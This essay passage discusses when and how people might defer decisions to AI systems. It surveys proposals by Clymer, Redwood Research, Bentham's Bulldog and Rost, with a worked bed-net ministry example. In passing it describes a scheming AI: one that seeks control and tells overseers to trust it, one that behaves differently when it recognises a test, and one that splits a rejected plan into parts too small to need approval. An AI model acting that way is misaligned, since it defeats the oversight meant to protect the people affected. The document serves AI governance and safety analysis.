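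Clymer's 2025 proposal applies a similar comparison to a company's safety researchers. He argues that replacing them with AI agents improves safety if the agents meet two conditions. They must be more capable than the researchers in every way that matters to the task. They must also be more trustworthy, meaning they are about as safe as they appear, so that they stay safer than the researchers until the task is finished.

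Human oversight isn't always safer, because people leak secrets, make mistakes and stop paying attention to alarms. Clymer thinks a developer could test AI agents' capability much as employers assess job applicants, by talking to them and watching them work for several months. The developer could also train a version on data that excludes safety research from 2024, to see whether it rediscovers the results.

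Clymer expects the trust condition to be harder to verify. The most direct support would be evidence that the agents are not scheming and will look for flaws in one another as the work becomes more difficult. But if the agents are all copies of one system, the same bad argument could persuade them all, while a human who had stayed involved might have noticed the change. He therefore wants the agents' failures to be no more alike than a human's and an agent's would be. He also suggests rewarding agents that catch others misbehaving, and showing that years of further human research would be unlikely to change the decision.

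Clymer also suggests asking an AI adviser whether people should trust it with the work. This has the same weakness as asking the flood engineer whether the engineer should decide, since an adviser that seeks control will say yes. He recommends combining this approach with others, partly because researchers need their own understanding of what the adviser should consider.

His conditions don't establish how safe the agents are in absolute terms. If the researchers would probably fail to prevent a disaster, agents that were slightly less likely to fail would meet them. Clymer says he compares only the safety of the two options and does not attempt a full cost-benefit analysis.

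### A basin and an indifference point

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a February 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers what to do if developers have little time. The AIs would do nearly all the work of building safer successors, handling outside threats and choosing a strategy. They would still accept correction from some group of people, who would keep control of long-term questions about values, such as how to govern the Earth.

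The AIs must not be scheming, but Redwood Research treats that as a separate problem and mostly assumes that developers have solved it. The post also assumes that nobody has tampered with the training data and that the AIs don't behave differently when they recognise a test. These are large assumptions, given how little passing a test can show about a scheming system. Even if they hold, the AIs must also be wise and competent at work that nobody can easily check, and must try to do it well. An AI that doesn't want power could still give a plausible but careless answer to a hard question about strategy.

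Redwood Research hopes that the first AIs won't have to be perfect, because AIs that are good enough will make their successors more aligned, wiser and more competent, and those successors will do the same. Its post calls this condition the "Basin of Good Deference". The basin consists of the starting points from which flaws shrink over the generations. If each generation passes on 80% of its flaws, about 11% remain after ten generations. If each generation instead makes the flaws 20% worse, they become about six times as large over the same period.

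According to the post, something like this basin probably exists, but it may not be easy to reach. Staying in it also takes work, which might be negligible or ten times the work of making AI more capable. If a new generation takes a month to build and keeping it safe adds 50%, a careful developer falls two weeks behind a rival that skips the safety work. Redwood Research guesses that, after a good start and with a lead of about a month, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. This guess is about systems that don't exist yet, so it shouldn't be very reassuring.

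Redwood Research recommends deferring to an AI only slightly above the minimum capability needed, rather than waiting for a much more capable one, because a weaker system is less likely to be scheming and easier to oversee. Waiting for a faster AI may also save little time. Suppose people need three months to make deference safe, and the AI then has work that would take people 20 months. The whole process takes four months if the AI works at 20 times human speed, and just over three if it works at 500 times.

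Even the least capable AI that an overseer could defer to on unfamiliar questions might need to learn as efficiently as the best human experts. If such an AI trained on far more data than any person could read, it might quickly become superhuman, and the overseer would have no AI of modest ability to defer to.

Redwood Research uses the term "indifference point" for the level of quality at which deferring to an AI becomes better than the alternatives. If the chance of disaster is 40% without deferring and 35% with it, the AI is past that point. A 35% risk is still not safe, and Redwood warns that deferring at the indifference point may become extremely risky as time runs out.

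### Handing over moral decisions as well

Bentham's Bulldog would eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, including the moral ones that Redwood Research wants to leave to people. Six conditions should come first:

- **Alignment:** There should be strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming. They might consistently behave well in important situations where they could misbehave, or researchers might be able to read their motives from their internal workings.
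- **Philosophical aptitude:** The AIs should want to find moral truths and sometimes reach views that people don't hold. Professional philosophers could judge whether the AIs are better than the best humans.
- **No lock-in:** They should remain willing to revise their values when they meet new evidence, and not make their present ones permanent.
- **Coherence:** Their preferences should be stable and change only for good reasons, which is not yet true of current systems.
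- **Intelligence:** AIs slightly more intelligent than people could make some important decisions, but should take over most of them only when they are vastly superior.
- **Testing:** They should first do well at decisions with lower stakes, such as running a company. There should then be a period in which people make the major decisions after consulting them.

The condition against lock-in can conflict with the condition requiring coherence. An AI that abandons a value after hearing a new argument may be reflecting well, or someone may have talked it out of a value it should have kept. To tell which, the overseer has to judge the argument, and the AI may be much better at that than the overseer.

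| Proposal | Values | Trust | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues, 2024 | Advisers consistently give their best judgement | Advisers judge safety at least as reliably as people do | Risk of catastrophe below a set limit, such as 0.1% |
| Clymer, 2025 | Agents behave more safely than the researchers for the whole task | Agents are more capable than the researchers and as safe as they appear | Safer than continuing human oversight |
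| Redwood Research | No scheming, real effort on work nobody can check, and acceptance of correction | Wisdom close to that of top experts, and tests that aren't misleading | Better than the alternatives, even if still risky |
| Bentham's Bulldog | No scheming, a desire to find moral truths, and openness to changing values | Evidence about motives, stable preferences, and success at lower stakes | Much better decisions than people would make |

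All four proposals depend on evidence about the AI's motives, which is hard to get. They differ most on moral decisions. If the ministry's system met Redwood Research's conditions, the ministry could defer to it about what will happen to the bats, but people would still decide whether to eliminate a species. Under the six conditions of Bentham's Bulldog, people might eventually leave that decision to an AI too.

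### Deferring on some decisions and not others

Most overseers can defer to an AI on some tasks long before they can justify deferring on everything. Redwood Research gives the example of AIs that people can safely defer to on everything except strategy. People could make the strategic choices until later systems were good enough to make them.

The ministry can also divide decisions by how much is at stake. Suppose its system plans 10,000 deliveries of bed nets a year. A good plan gains 1 unit, a bad one loses 10, and 1% of the plans are bad. If a reviewer would notice half of the bad ones, reviewing a plan saves 0.01 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.05 units on average. If the time each review takes is worth more than that, the ministry should stop reviewing every plan. The ministry's check on the gene drive reduced the expected harm by 50 units, which justifies a thousand times as much effort.

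A limit on each decision is not enough, because small decisions add up. An AI that can spend $10,000 without asking can spend $100 million in 10,000 decisions. A misaligned system could also split a plan the ministry would reject into parts too small to need approval. The ministry should also limit the total and have somebody review the decisions' combined effect.

Being able to withdraw the AI's authority greatly lowers the action threshold. If the system is aligned and all its delivery plans are good, the ministry gains 10,000 units over the year. If it is misaligned and makes bad plans all year without anyone noticing, the ministry loses 100,000. The threshold is then 100,000/110,000, or about 0.91. But suppose the ministry audits a random 1% of plans, recognises any bad ones among them and immediately takes back control. On average, it will discover the problem after 100 bad plans and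 a loss of 1,000 units, which lowers the threshold to 1,000/11,000, or about 0.09.

So the ministry could reasonably let a system it hardly trusts plan deliveries. But the calculation assumes that no plan can lose more than 10 units and that the ministry can take back control. Good delivery plans also wouldn't justify trusting the system with more important decisions, since it might be scheming.

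### Keeping the power to take decisions back

An expiry date is one way to keep standing deference revocable, because the arrangement ends unless someone justifies continuing it. Clymer and colleagues propose that an approval should last for a fixed period and that regulators should have to reassess the system before extending it. Auditors would monitor the system throughout and withdraw the approval if new evidence undermined the case for it. Outside experts would also prepare a "risk case" against the system, so that evaluators hear more than the developer's arguments.

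The Romans used a similar limit for their dictators, who held emergency powers for at most six months. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes how Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, resolved a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. But Cincinnatus was not much more capable than other Romans, and he would have faced consequences for refusing to leave. A far more capable AI might face no such consequences, so an expiry date would work only if the AI accepted it or people could enforce it.

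People must also still know how to do the work. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* compares delegating work to AI with outsourcing, which can erode a company's own abilities, and gives Boeing's 787 Dreamliner as an example. The article recommends keeping enough expertise to specify the work, integrate and assess the results, and replace the supplier if necessary. Assessing the results takes fewer staff than doing all the work, but replacing the supplier may take nearly as many.

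Suppose the ministry has 20 people who can plan deliveries and needs at least 12 to do it without the AI. If 15% leave each year and nobody replaces them, about 10 remain after four years. The minister would still have the legal right to switch off the AI, but villages would then go without nets. The ministry could prevent this by hiring new planners and having them plan one district by hand every few months. This would be an extra expense while the AI worked well, so a finance minister would be tempted to cut it.

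Bentham's Bulldog suggests a legal process, similar to a constitutional convention, by which people could take back power from AIs. It would also depend on enough people knowing how to run what they took back.

### Gradual disempowerment and capture

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI ever seized power, a process they call gradual disempowerment. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters, and a strike would have little effect if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

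Even if each overseer decides carefully and has good reason to defer to AI, the combined result could be one that nobody would have chosen. A hospital, a bank and a ministry might each keep the right to take back control, but a bank that used this right alone could lose its customers to banks that kept using AI.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that a good transfer of power to AI might look rather like gradual disempowerment, and thinks the real danger is transferring power to AIs that only maximise profits. Even a gradual process would include definite steps where people could insist on conditions, such as giving AIs control over the legal system. That is a reasonable answer if people still have enough influence by then, but if Kulveit and colleagues are right, people may have lost much of it before anyone proposes such a step.

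Capture is a different danger, in which a company or government secretly makes an AI serve its own interests. Such an AI could be perfectly aligned with whoever controls it, so solving alignment would not help everyone else. For example, if a minister's party controlled the system that planned bed-net deliveries, villages that voted for the party might always get nets first.

To prevent this, Bentham's Bulldog suggests building the most powerful AIs in an international project, or acting only when AIs from several competing companies agree. Agreement is poor protection against a flaw all the systems share, but it may work better against capture, because a plan that secretly benefits one company will usually harm its rivals. This safeguard would fail if a single government could pressure all the companies.

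### Accepting the arrangement for other people

A patient can choose to follow an AI's medical advice and accept the risk, but a minister who hands malaria policy over to an AI accepts the risk for millions of people, many of whom may object. Rost asks whether "bounded superintelligent authority" could be legitimate even with strong safeguards. Under this arrangement, an AI far more capable than any human institution would have authority over a limited matter, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Existing governments would keep all their other powers, people could suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and the arrangement would end unless they regularly renewed it.

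Rost assumes that the AI is at least trying to do its job, and still finds serious failures on four of six tests that political theorists apply to powerful institutions. Better institutions might solve two of these problems: keeping the AI's role limited and making sure that society can cope if the AI fails. The other two would need new political theory.

One of those problems is public justification. The philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if citizens can assess the reasons for how it is used. Better tools might reveal an AI's reasoning if it is hidden, but no tool would help if people couldn't follow the reasoning even with full access to it. Being right wouldn't be enough to make the AI's use of power legitimate, because knowing more than other people doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule them.

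The other problem is domination. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. The subjects of a kind king are unfree in this sense, and so are people under a benevolent AI that they can't effectively challenge.

Safeguards may also fail together, because every check on a far more capable AI depends on whether people can judge its work. If they can't, the checks may all miss the same abuses, just as AI systems with a shared flaw may all give the same bad advice. By contrast, politicians can question a central bank's governor and appoint someone else even if the bank keeps some of its reasoning secret.

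Rost thinks the most promising defence comes from Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. On this view, people don't need to understand the authority's reasoning, but they do need to assess its results. They can do this for bed-net deliveries, but it is much harder for a policy that changes a whole ecosystem.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that people already hand over power to elected representatives and don't let children vote, so what matters may be the quality of decisions and not who makes them. Most future minds may also be digital, in which case keeping all power in human hands would exclude most of those affected. That argument depends on digital minds having interests that count morally. The comparison with representatives mainly supports arrangements that people can end, because voters can remove a government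 they dislike without proving it was wrong.

These objections are strongest when the AI is so far ahead of people that nobody can judge its work. A ministry whose staff can still audit its system is closer to a parliament overseeing a central bank. The ministry should at least tell citizens which decisions it has handed over to the system and give them a way to challenge the results.

### The risks of waiting

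Continuing to decide case by case can be dangerous. Redwood Research lists threats that could arrive in the meantime, including other developers' misaligned AIs, hostile governments and terrorists with access to AI. The draft *Types of Handoff to AIs* predicts that powerful people will trust AIs too early but wait too long to let them make decisions. Misaligned AIs could then do enormous harm, while the need for human approval would slow down the good that AIs could do. The draft allows that trusting AIs before letting them decide might still make sense, because an honest and obedient AI may have different long-term goals from its overseer, just as an honest chief executive may take a charity in a direction its board dislikes.

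Postponing deference while making AI more capable could be the worst option, because the system developers eventually defer to would be more likely to be scheming. Redwood Research worries that developers will be tempted to do this, since handing over control sounds more frightening than building a more powerful system.

Suppose deferring today has a 35% chance of ending in disaster and never deferring has a 40% chance. Waiting a year adds a 5% chance of disaster from another source. If developers stop increasing capabilities and use the year to reduce the risk of deferring to 20%, the total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.80, or 24%, so waiting is much better. If they keep building more capable systems and the risk of deferring rises to 40%, the total is 43%, and deferring today would have been better.
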